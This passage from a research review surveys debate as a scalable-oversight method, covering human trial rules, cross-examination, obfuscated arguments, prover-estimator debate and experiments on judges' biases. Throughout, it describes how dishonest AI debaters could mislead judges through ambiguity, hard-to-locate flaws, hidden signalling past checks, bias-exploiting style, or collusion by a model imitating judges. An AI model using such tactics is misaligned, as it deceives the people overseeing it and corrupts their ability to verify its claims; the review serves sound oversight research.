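A debater who wants the judge to accept 26 has to give a false figure for one of the halves, say 14 for the last two numbers. When the opponent challenges that figure, the debate narrows to those two numbers. The judge adds them, and the debater who gave the false figure loses the whole debate. Speaking last gives no advantage, because the judge ignores a debater's silence if they had no time to reply.

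The rule works only if opponents notice false statements and choose to challenge them. Christiano agreed that this won't be true early in training. He wrote that even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge, and that the open research question is how much a judge can infer from that. Demski came to think that his concerns could be met if debate's supporters made a less ambitious claim for it. He remained sceptical about arguments too big for a person to follow as a whole, where a debater might reason in a circle too large for the debate to expose. Christiano replied that a circular argument wouldn't appeal to a judge who is unsure of the claims at the bottom, since she would also doubt the claims that depend on them. But he also said that he mostly cared about the ambitious version.

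### Rules from trials with people

Christiano could be fairly specific because he had already helped to test such rules. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, in which people took the place of the AI debaters. Many of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their early, free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

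A dishonest debater could avoid giving a straight answer. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a question in return. The team therefore divided debates into rounds. Each new round covered one claim from the previous round and one objection to it, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This stopped debaters from leading the judge away from the weak part of an argument.

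Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by speaking first or more compellingly about how to approach the problem. They could break it down in the wrong way and then make claims that were individually true but led to a false answer, while the honest debater only objected. Under the new rules, each side presented an argument of two to four claims at the same time, and then each objected to the other's argument. Each argument had to fit in 250 characters.

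The rules also prevented debaters from ignoring an objection. A debater had to either concede it, which made it part of that debater's own argument, or challenge it and risk the whole debate on it. If debaters challenged several objections, the dishonest debater chose which one to pursue. Barnes and colleagues set this rule out of caution, since they hadn't settled on a good way to choose.

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. This largely answers Demski's worry about judges who report their beliefs. If one of two debaters never lies, catching one in a lie shows that the other is the honest one, and an honest judge should change her mind completely. The assumption is often false, but they argue that this doesn't affect the best strategy, because honesty is still best if it beats every form of dishonesty under these instructions. The false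 assumption might matter in training, where a system that lies a little less than before may get no reward for the improvement.

They were also unsure what a judge should infer when a debater concedes an objection. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to try any objection with better odds. The honest debater, who is already likely to win, may concede a bad objection because contesting it would be riskier. The team told judges in its instructions that a conceded objection was probably valid, but was fairly sure that this was wrong.

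### Cross-examination

Once debates concentrated on a single claim, ambiguity became the main problem. One argument in the physics debates was that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean only the ice, whose displacement does increase, but without making the water spill over. It could also mean the ice and the air inside it, in which case an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. A dishonest debater can wait to see which part of the argument the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that protects it. Judges can't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters also have to describe unfamiliar things in very few words.

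Barnes and colleagues' remedy is to let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen what came later, so it can't adapt its answer to the attack. The debater may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the answers agree, the opponent is committed to one meaning, and the debater can attack whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. If they disagree, the judge can see the contradiction.

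Their worked example is the false claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater says that three primes are in the range up to 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but 5 has been counted twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the range contains only one prime, 7. In cross-examination, the dishonest debater says that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10, and then loses because that range doesn't contain two primes.

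The same question would expose the argument that defends the flawed sorting program by using "list" in two senses. An earlier copy of the system would have to say whether a row of twelve numbers counts as a list. If it does, the claim that ten sweeps put every list in order is false. If it doesn't, the conclusion about every list doesn't follow. Barstad needs a predicted answer to a question about the link between two steps, whereas here the opponent has a reason to look for the link and ask about it.

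People can't be copied the way AI systems can, so Barnes and colleagues let human debaters go back to an earlier round and replay the debate when an answer surprised the other side. This only works if the players cooperate in good faith. The team also suggested pairing debaters and keeping one partner out of the room, but hadn't tried this. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE. It also requires a system to be hard for one copy of itself to predict while agreeing with other copies. The team thinks the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever pair of strategies is used, at least one side would want to switch. Training on it could therefore be unstable.

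Later designs don't always include cross-examination. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on a version of debate in which judges see only the final claims, and it acknowledges that a term could change its meaning between subclaims in that version.

Even when cross-examination works, a debater can still slant what the judge hears. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which a debater reports a probability for each step of a calculation. The opponent can stop the debate and have a report checked, but the check tolerates small inaccuracies. A debater can therefore shade many reports slightly, still win with the right answer, and use the pattern to convey information about something else. The amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. More generally, a debater who has to be right can still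 choose which true things to mention, in what order and how to frame them. Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for a persistent slant, which means more work for the judge. Because their result comes from a model and not from trials with people, it shows that the weakness exists but gives little indication of how much harm it would do.

### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

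All of these rules reduce the debate to a small question that the judge is supposed to answer correctly. In 2018, Irving and colleagues were already unsure whether judges would. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so an opponent might correctly expose a lie and still lose. Irving and colleagues also asked whether a judge can check a simple inference full of words she doesn't understand, or follow a debate of a hundred statements when she can keep only three in mind at once.

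Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to make debate tolerate some of these errors. By then he was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He assumes that judges don't make too many mistakes, but that nobody knows where the mistakes are. Write *H(x)* for the human's answer to a question *x*, μ for a probability distribution over questions, and ε for a small number such as 1%. The assumption is

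Pr(*H(x)* is wrong) ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ.

The opponent then receives a new power. It chooses a rule *R* that marks some questions as rejected, with *R(x)* = 1 for a rejected question and 0 for any other. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the human, the opponent may replace the human's answer with any answer it likes. The only limit is

Pr(*R(x)* = 1) ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ.

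If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the side defending a claim can win if and only if it has an argument robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions. The opponent doesn't have to prove that the human was wrong on the questions it rejects, because the defender must be able to win even if the human was wrong on them.

To see how demanding this is, suppose there are 300 possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, so the opponent may overwrite three answers. The defender of the sound sorting program has three lines of argument, each depending on different questions to the judge. The opponent overwrites one answer in each line, and the defender loses. With a fourth separate line, the defender wins, because three overwritten answers can't damage all four. But if all the lines share a question, the opponent needs to overwrite only the answer to that question.

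*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses a related measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is roughly the number of separate groups of smaller answers that could each overturn the conclusion if they changed. An honest debater can win by finding a way to break up the question that keeps this number low. Debates can allow more fragile arguments, but checking them takes more computation.

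*R* covers every possible question, so it would be far too long to write down. To get around this, Irving borrows a technique from cross-examination. At the start, the designers save a snapshot of the opponent, which he calls Cliff. Whenever a question comes up, a fresh copy of Cliff, with no memory of earlier questions, decides whether to reject it. The designers first test Cliff on questions drawn from μ. With ε at 1%, it should reject no more than about ten in a thousand. The weakness is that Cliff must predict which questions will matter before the debate happens. Irving suggests that designers might build up the rule gradually as the debate proceeds, but he isn't sure how.

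### Which questions to count

The rule depends heavily on μ, the distribution of questions over which errors are counted. Suppose judges are wrong about 1% of the questions that people normally ask them. Trained debaters could steer every debate towards that 1%, and the judges would then be wrong every time, even though their error rate on normal questions hadn't changed.

The 2018 digit experiment shows this on a small scale. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly randomly across the digits. In debates, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar pattern when AI systems do research on AI safety, with optimisation leaving mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

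Designers could count errors over normal questions or over the questions that trained debaters actually put to judges, and each choice has a drawback. If they use normal questions, and every question in a debate comes from the troublesome 1%, the opponent is allowed to overwrite every answer. A strong enough opponent could then stop any false claim, but also every true claim that depends on those questions. If the designers use the debaters' own questions, the opponent is allowed to overwrite only one answer in a hundred. The judges may be wrong about nearly all of those questions, so false claims could win.

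Irving notes that designers can at least observe which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know the distribution of normal questions. In both cases, the limit on human error is still an assumption.

### Choosing ε without an answer key

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to AI alignment discussions, objected in a comment on Irving's post that he couldn't see how experiments could verify ε. Counting a judge's mistakes requires knowing the right answers, and nobody knows them for many of the questions people would want judges to answer.

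Irving replied that more effort sometimes produces more accurate answers. Designers could give the same questions to individual judges and then to larger teams with more expertise and more time. If they also know μ, which he admits is hard to do, they can learn something about ε from the comparison. If the teams correctly overturn 30 of 1,000 individual answers, for example, the individuals were wrong at least 3% of the time. But the comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes that the teams share with the individuals, and those are the systematic errors that the rule is meant to handle.

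Irving's other suggestion was that designers raise ε until the system can no longer make progress on its task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. He concedes that this option "isn't amazing". It gives the most protection compatible with useful work, but that protection may not be enough. If the system stops being useful when ε reaches 2% and the judges are wrong about 5% of questions, the assumption behind the rule is false.

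Wei Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to survive. He imagined a judge who always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and a debate about one particular program. If errors are counted over all programs, the programs relevant to the debate are a tiny fraction, so the opponent could overwrite every useful answer from the judge. The defender could then establish only what it could have proved without the judge. Irving's reply doesn't address this analogy. The problem looks serious for any narrow question, because an opponent who may overwrite 1% of a million equally likely answers can overwrite 10,000 of them, while the five-step argument for the sound sorting program depends on only five.

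Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple. Tired or rushed people make more mistakes, many of them close to random, while someone being manipulated makes mistakes in a predictable direction. He wanted a much more detailed account of how people err, including how their skills differ. This would bring debate closer to Barstad's interest in facts about each judge.

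### The assumption of good human input

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how much debate still depends on its judges. In a safety case, a developer argues, with evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe. The sketch describes an enormous computation that would set out every argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human to judge each path. This computation is too large to run, so debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following only one path. If people are systematically wrong, the full computation may give a wrong answer, and a debate that works perfectly will reproduce it. Irving makes this point in a later comment, where he calls it a big issue and hopes that better rules can handle part of it.

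The sketch therefore assumes that simulated human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates produce. It divides this assumption into the claims that people's systematic error is limited and that the model imitating them adds only limited systematic error of its own. Random errors should cancel out during training.

To test the first claim, the sketch proposes trial debates. In mathematics, experimenters could compare judges' verdicts with known answers, but good results there might not carry over to other subjects. Elsewhere, they could look for known biases, but would miss undiscovered ones. It is also unclear how low the error has to be. The main danger with the imitating model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Barstad's predicted verdicts would have the same problem.

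To make the assumption easier to defend, the sketch considers only AI research and development and excludes questions that involve value judgments, reasoning that people are probably less biased there. But Irving gives an example of bias in that field: people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Research also often depends on many related findings. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that existing forms of debate may not work for such research because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

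According to the sketch, good human input will probably be one of the hardest parts of the whole argument to secure. It expresses tentative optimism that the right tools could help judges do better, and that designers could find out how many judges to use and what kind. It also suggests letting debaters block types of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. That would be an admission rule much like Barstad's, except that a debater would apply it during the debate.

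## The view that human agreement is the wrong standard

Barstad's scheme filters arguments differently from debate, but both reward an AI system for getting people to agree with it. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, thinks this is the wrong thing to reward. He gave his reasons in December 2022, in a post and in an online exchange with Barstad.

### Rewarding what convinces

Steiner criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, iterated amplification and debate. In the first, people rate a system's answers and training favours whatever they approve of. He expects such a system to learn whatever makes the rater press the "approve" button, including deception. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants, and developers train a new system to match the combined answer. The result depends on what the people choose to pass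 on. He says debate is an attempt to hack the humans from the start.

He thinks this matters mainly because people make systematic mistakes and find some lies more compelling than the truth. He cites the previous five years of politics as evidence, and warns readers not to conclude that only other people fall for comfortable lies. He doesn't count a method as a solution if it works only when people become rational.

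Steiner also objects to a common way of rescuing these methods. People who notice that a method rewards deception may treat deception as a separate problem that needs its own solution. He thinks research on preventing deception is reasonable, but that it doesn't justify keeping the faulty objective.

One commenter thought such failures were unlikely to cause human extinction, and that people would eventually notice and fix them. Steiner answered that his standard was more ambitious. He wants a system's incentives to favour the best actions, and a failure can matter to him even if it doesn't kill everyone. The commenter replied that as long as people stay alive and in charge, they can correct them through trial and error, innovation and regulation.

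Politics is fairly weak evidence about AI debate in particular, since voters seldom read two opposing cases under rules that make each side answer the other. But Steiner's argument explains why an opponent can't fully solve the problem, since the judge still has to believe the opponent's correction.

### What Steiner and Barstad disagree about

Steiner's first impression of Barstad's proposal was that the scoring function was "doing a whole lot of work". It reminded him of epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to keep the Earth at the centre. Barstad agreed that it was doing a lot of work, and stated the objection more sharply than Steiner had, saying that a scoring function has to separate good arguments from bad ones and that anyone who could write such a function would have more or less solved alignment already.

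Barstad disagreed with this, and the rest of his comment suggests why. The function only has to recognise some of the good arguments that people judge reliably, which is much easier than recognising every good argument. Nobody can write down what makes an argument good in general, but one valid type of inference can be written as a one-line template. Designers would still have to find enough templates to support useful conclusions, and Barstad hopes that AI systems could help. His reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the scheme still depends on finding those templates.

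Steiner also rejected the idea that good arguments should never support contradictory conclusions. People often think by comparing arguments for and against something, and he would treat arguments as drafts in that process, not as its final product. For instance, the thousand successful tests on short lists count a little in favour of the sorting program, but nobody tried a long list, which counts against it. A sensible engineer would want to hear both points.

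Barstad replied that people can mean two things when they call an argument convincing. It may have moved them somewhat, enough to tentatively assume its conclusion, or it may have firmly shown that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, although an assumption could be wrong or they could have missed something. He considers both useful, but would build a network almost entirely from firm arguments, perhaps more than 99.9% of it. He accepts that this excludes many good arguments, but it lets designers treat a contradiction as a sign that something has gone wrong.

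He also suggested stating the tentative part openly in the network. A step might be that if people update their beliefs by certain principles, then one claim follows from another. Mathematicians who disagree about a principle of logic can still agree on what follows from it. In the sorting case, a judge could accept that if each successful test should raise her confidence by a certain amount, then a thousand of them should raise it to 95%. This step is firm, but the hard part is deciding whether each test should raise her confidence by that amount. To decide that, somebody has to weigh the number of tests against the shortness of the lists, which is the kind of thinking Steiner had in mind. Barstad's reply works where firm arguments exist, as in mathematics and much of software. He was unsure how much other reasoning could take this form.

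Their deepest disagreement is about human assessment. Steiner doesn't consider people's ability to evaluate arguments a source of ground truth, even under carefully chosen conditions. Barstad answered, "Rhetorically I might ask, what would the alternatives be?" and went through some candidates. Scientists need arguments to interpret their observations. A program's output supports a claim only if people have reason to think the program tests it. A mathematical proof is a kind of argument, and even a computer-checked proof needs a further argument that its symbols match what people care about. He added that a network could refer to experimental data and program output, so a lot of the work of building and testing AI systems could happen inside it.

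Barstad is right that all of these depend on human judgement, but some need much less of it than others. If the engineer, the student and the lawyer all accept an argument for the flawed sorting program, they can still discover their mistake just by running the program once on the list of twelve numbers and reading the output.

Barstad's list also doesn't address Steiner's worry about incentives. Careful argument may be the best guide people have when they think for themselves, but it could still be a mistake to reward a powerful system for whatever passes as careful argument. Barstad's better answer is that people are reliable under the right conditions, but neither he nor Steiner offered experiments on this. Steiner's alternative is also underdeveloped. He says that AI systems and their designers will have to grapple with contradiction, but he doesn't give a procedure for doing so.

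### Flaws that nobody can find

Steiner worries about judges who make mistakes. While testing debate, Barnes and Christiano found another problem that could arise even if the judge were right about every step she saw. *Debate update* (2020) reports that their new rules had dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but that a dishonest debater could often still build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

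In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The argument has so many steps, and so few bad ones, that a search is unlikely to find an error. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers chose because it is hard to factor. The honest debater reports the result of a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. So the honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest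 proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there isn't one. For the physics problems in their experiments, the honest debater had no such argument. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every one of these problems, and it would look much like an honest one. Honest arguments were also long, and some already had around 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out. For the honest side to win on the smallest claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

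Experts may still sense that something is wrong with an obfuscated argument. But they often owe such instincts to long experience and can't justify them to a layperson step by step.

A debater can build these arguments from a false claim F and a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. The debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. The two claims are never both wrong, since in formal logic "A implies F" counts as true whenever A is false. Anyone who is unsure about A therefore can't tell which claim to attack.

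The debater can then split each claim again in the same way. After seven rounds, there are 128 claims, exactly one of them false, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checks ten at random will find it about 8% of the time.

### Why scoring each step doesn't help

A score based on an argument's weakest step, as in the earlier illustration of Barstad's scheme, ignores the argument's length. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be sound, that score is 0.99, and so is the average over all the steps. But the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

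Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct figure of 37%, but it gives the same figure to an honest argument in which every step is right if judges are only 99% sure of each. A pass mark of one half would exclude both arguments, and one third would admit both. An honest argument of this length would score 90% only if judges were about 99.9% sure of every step. That seems possible for simple logic, but much less so for claims about melting icebergs.

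Barstad's scheme does have one advantage over debate here, which is that its model predicts a verdict on every step of an argument, including the bad one. A debate follows a single path through the argument, so one of the debaters has to know where to look. Barnes and Christiano mention a very similar solution, in which both debaters write out their whole proof and a model trained to imitate a human checks all of it. This would catch any flaw that a person would recognise on reaching it, as long as the proof is short enough to write out.

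*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why it may not be practical to justify a trained system's answers in terms people can check. The system may rely on shortcuts that people can't check directly, and justifying a single shortcut in human terms can take many steps. If an argument uses 10,000 shortcuts and each takes 10,000 steps to justify, the full justification takes 100 million steps. Debate was supposed to avoid most of this work. The opponent would pick the one shortcut it considered wrong, and the first debater would justify only that one, for a total of about 20,000 steps. But if one of the 10,000 shortcuts gives a wrong answer and neither side knows which, the opponent has to check them all, and debate no longer reduces the work.

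The same post suggests letting the opponent set similar problems for which it already knows the solution. In the factoring case, it could multiply two large primes and ask the first debater to factor the product. A debater who can't do this probably also doesn't know that RSA-2048 has no factors in a given range. This remedy works only in some cases.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes the main reply to obfuscated arguments, a game in which nobody has to find the flaw. For comparison, someone reviewing a long, tangled program may be fairly sure that it has a bug without being able to point to it. If she had to pick a line to attack, she would probably pick a sound one. In the new game, she would only have to say how likely each part is to be right.

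One AI system, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and the probability of each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then chooses a subclaim to divide further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat these steps until the subclaims are small enough for a human to judge.

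In each round, the rules compare the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability that its new estimates imply. The prover's average reward for the round is

stake × call × (new implied probability − earlier probability),

where the call is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. For example, if the estimator first gave a claim 0.9 but its estimates for the parts imply only 0.6, a prover who said "too high" earns 0.3 times the stake. A prover who said "too low" loses the same amount.

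In the last round, the human's judgement replaces the new implied probability. The stakes rise as the debate goes on, so an honest prover that eventually catches a lying estimator gains more than it lost in earlier rounds. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and give zero probability to all ten being true. It then rejects the conclusion without locating the flaw, which separate scores for each step can't do. To gain anything on average, the prover has to find a probability that is wrong in a direction it can predict. It could pick a subclaim at random and say that 90% is too low. If a human immediately determined whether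 that subclaim was true, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so its average gain would be zero.

The paper proves two things about this game. (Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the original main theorem, and are among the authors of the revised version of July 2026.) Write *d* for the number of times the prover divides a claim, and ρ for a measure of how fragile its argument is. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim correctly, and whose argument is no more fragile than ρ allows, earns on average at least

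1/ρ^(*d*+1),

however powerful or dishonest the estimator may be. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average earnings to at most

(probability that the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

Here η is a small margin that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. If η is negligible, a prover does better by being honest, because one who is right 60% of the time earns at most about 60% of the amount guaranteed to an honest prover.

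The estimator's computation is comparable to the prover's only if the prover divides each claim into very few parts, because it grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*) for *q* parts. That factor is about 16,000 for four parts and about 11 billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. Ordinary training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The guarantee also covers only average rewards, so the judge may still be unable to tell who is right in a particular debate.

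### What the stability assumption excludes

The number ρ comes from an assumption called stability. Stability requires that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being answered wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, however the errors are related. In the example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. About a quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of changing.

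An argument that needs all of its steps is far more fragile. With 100 steps, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to fail, if exactly one step went wrong every time. (With independent errors, the chance of failure is about 63%.)

Fragility also affects how many debates training requires. Suppose the prover divides a claim into ten parts, divides each of those into ten, and then does so once more. An opponent who picks parts at random finds a single hidden flaw about once in 1,000 debates. In prover-estimator debate, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ³ debates, which is 64 if ρ is 4. If every part is essential, ρ is 10 and the number rises to 1,000.

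When a true claim has only fragile arguments, the estimator can defeat them by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, and the prover loses despite being right. The game has to allow this because it can't distinguish fragile arguments from obfuscated ones. A dishonest prover gains nothing from using a fragile argument, so excluding them limits which true claims the prover can defend without letting in more false ones. This excludes many mathematical proofs, because each step is usually essential. The paper suggests that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the game for less exact ones. Barstad's strict templates might fill the same gap, because they best suit precise chains of reasoning.

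Barnes praised the formal work in an online comment in 2025, but she didn't think it solved the examples from 2020, where the challenge was to tell long, honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always have protected herself by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes hoped for a game that would also let the judge trust fragile arguments when the debaters have a quick way to find out which part is wrong.

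Prover-estimator debate doesn't answer Steiner either, because it treats the human's verdict in the last round as the truth. One commenter imagined judges who rate every cheerful claim as probable and every gloomy one as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it can word them to exploit this bias. The estimator then loses in the last round if it gives accurate probabilities and the judge disagrees, or in an earlier round if it copies the bias and its estimates contradict one another. The paper leaves such systematic errors to future work, whereas Irving designed his ε rule to tolerate them.

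## Whether limits on form and presentation keep out arguments for false claims

The case for each way of filtering arguments has so far rested mostly on reasoning and proofs. Researchers have tested some of the restrictions in experiments, but rarely one at a time. To measure the effect of one restriction, they would have to give similar judges the same questions with and without it, and change nothing else. Most of them wanted to know whether debate works better than consultancy, so they applied the same restrictions to both.

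In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions in one or two turns, and neither version significantly improved judges' accuracy. Later experiments with questions from the same collection, QuALITY, had better results, but they also used longer debates and more skilled debaters, so they don't show that any single rule caused the improvement.

### Checked quotations

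A debater who has read a story that the judge hasn't read could make up a plot. Michael and colleagues guarded against this with software that marked verbatim quotations. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, which have no opposing debater. Since quotations were marked in both, the difference of ten percentage points measures the effect of adding an opponent and can't show whether marking quotations helped.

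Checking quotations stops a debater from inventing evidence, but someone else has to produce the passages that the debater leaves out. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, although all their quotations were real and consultants quoted more new text per round than two debaters did together (402 characters against 362). In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

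In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI models as debaters. They generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. As in the Anthropic experiments, a tool labelled quotations as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

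These comparisons also keep the quotation rule in place, but Khan and colleagues varied it in a separate test. They let debaters submit only quotations, only prose, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge in all three versions. Allowing any prose helped the side with the wrong answer. Accuracy was lowest with prose alone, higher with both, and much higher still with quotations alone. The pattern was the same in consultancy.

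This is the clearest evidence that an admission rule can keep out arguments for false claims, and it supports Barstad's view that designers should let the arguing system write very little itself. However, the judge was an AI model, and people might react differently. The prose-only debaters also couldn't quote at all, so a fourth version with unchecked quotations was needed to show how much of the benefit came from the checking. The checking probably matters, since AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. A tool that deleted such quotations would be safer than one that labelled them.

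The quotation rule seems to be only a small obstacle to arguing for the right answer on these questions. Human judges got 12% of debates wrong, and Khan and colleagues read all of those transcripts to find out why. In 26% of them, or about 3% of all debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 67% of them, the honest debater chose poor quotations when better ones were available. But the researchers had selected questions on which readers with unlimited time all chose the same answer and found it unambiguous. The rule would presumably be a bigger obstacle on questions about a character's motives or the point of a story, where good readers disagree.

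Khan and colleagues allowed prose in their main experiments because it is more natural to read. They gave up some accuracy by doing so, but in a debate made only of quotations, the judge would have to work out unaided why each passage mattered.

### Persuasive style when the facts are fixed

Even if every fact in an argument is genuine, a debater can still choose how to present them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone could change people's verdicts. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect most suspected by readers of a mystery website. Both debaters had the whole story, but the judges saw only the debate.

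Each debate had six speeches. The two sides took turns describing the scene, then making their accusations, then answering each other. Debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked but couldn't invent facts or bring in outside information.

Liu and colleagues then rewrote some of the speeches to appeal to one of four known weaknesses in human judgment. People tend to give too much weight to what they hear first (anchoring), overlook common logical fallacies, trust technical or legal-sounding language, and take length as a sign of quality. For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 altered ones, with two variants for each combination of style and side, for a total of 68 debates. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

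Overall, the altered styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Of the judges, 66.9% chose the side that spoke first when its own speeches were altered, and 49.7% did when its opponent's were. The 8.6 points are half the difference between these two percentages.

| Weakness targeted | Shift towards the altered side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
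|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Overlooked fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Trust in jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Preference for length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Only about 75 people judged each style, and none of the four effects is statistically significant by itself. The results don't show that any style works better than the others, so a designer couldn't use the data to decide whether to ban jargon or padding first.

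The overall figure should also be treated with caution. Before the study, Liu and colleagues tried each altered debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The debates were therefore unusually promising attempts at manipulation. More importantly, the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent was still answering the plain version and couldn't point out that the new one was padded or fallacious. Debate depends on such replies, so the effect might be smaller against an opponent who could respond, though it might be larger if a system had trained for a long time to find the styles that work best.

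In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used an altered style. Compared with that baseline, altering the first speaker's style gained nothing, and the whole shift came from altering the second speaker's. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this could be chance.

A more basic problem is that the judges were barely better than chance at finding the culprit. They were right about 52% of the time overall and 51% in the plain debates. The debates may still have helped, because the researchers deliberately chose plausible innocent suspects and had no comparison group of judges who answered without a debate. But people who are close to guessing are probably easier to sway with style than people who have found decisive evidence.

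Noticing the manipulation helped judges only in part. Of the 297 people who judged an altered debate, 88 correctly identified the altered side as the more biased one. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no better at naming the culprit (52% against 51%), because the altered side accused the right person in half of the debates. A scoring function that rejected jargon and padding would have the same limitation. It would remove an unfair advantage from whichever side had one, but the judges would still have to find the truth by other means. Such a rule should rarely keep out an honest argument, because an honest system can usually restate it in plain words.

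Liu and colleagues also asked people to explain their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest. This advantage came almost entirely from a story about a stolen necklace, where marks in a carpet revealed the thief, so it is weak support for a rule that favours physical evidence. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect people from being swayed by style, since 69% of those who relied on it in altered debates sided with the altered speaker.

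### New evidence in rebuttals

The detective debates also had a rule that rebuttals couldn't introduce new evidence. Competitive debating has similar rules, because otherwise the last speaker could produce a surprising fact that nobody has time to answer. All 68 debates followed the rule, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

The ban could also do harm. Suppose the system defending the flawed sorting program doesn't mention the program's thousand successful tests until its main argument. The best reply is a list of twelve numbers that the program fails to sort. If the opponent hasn't already mentioned that list, the ban keeps it out, and the misleading report goes unrefuted.

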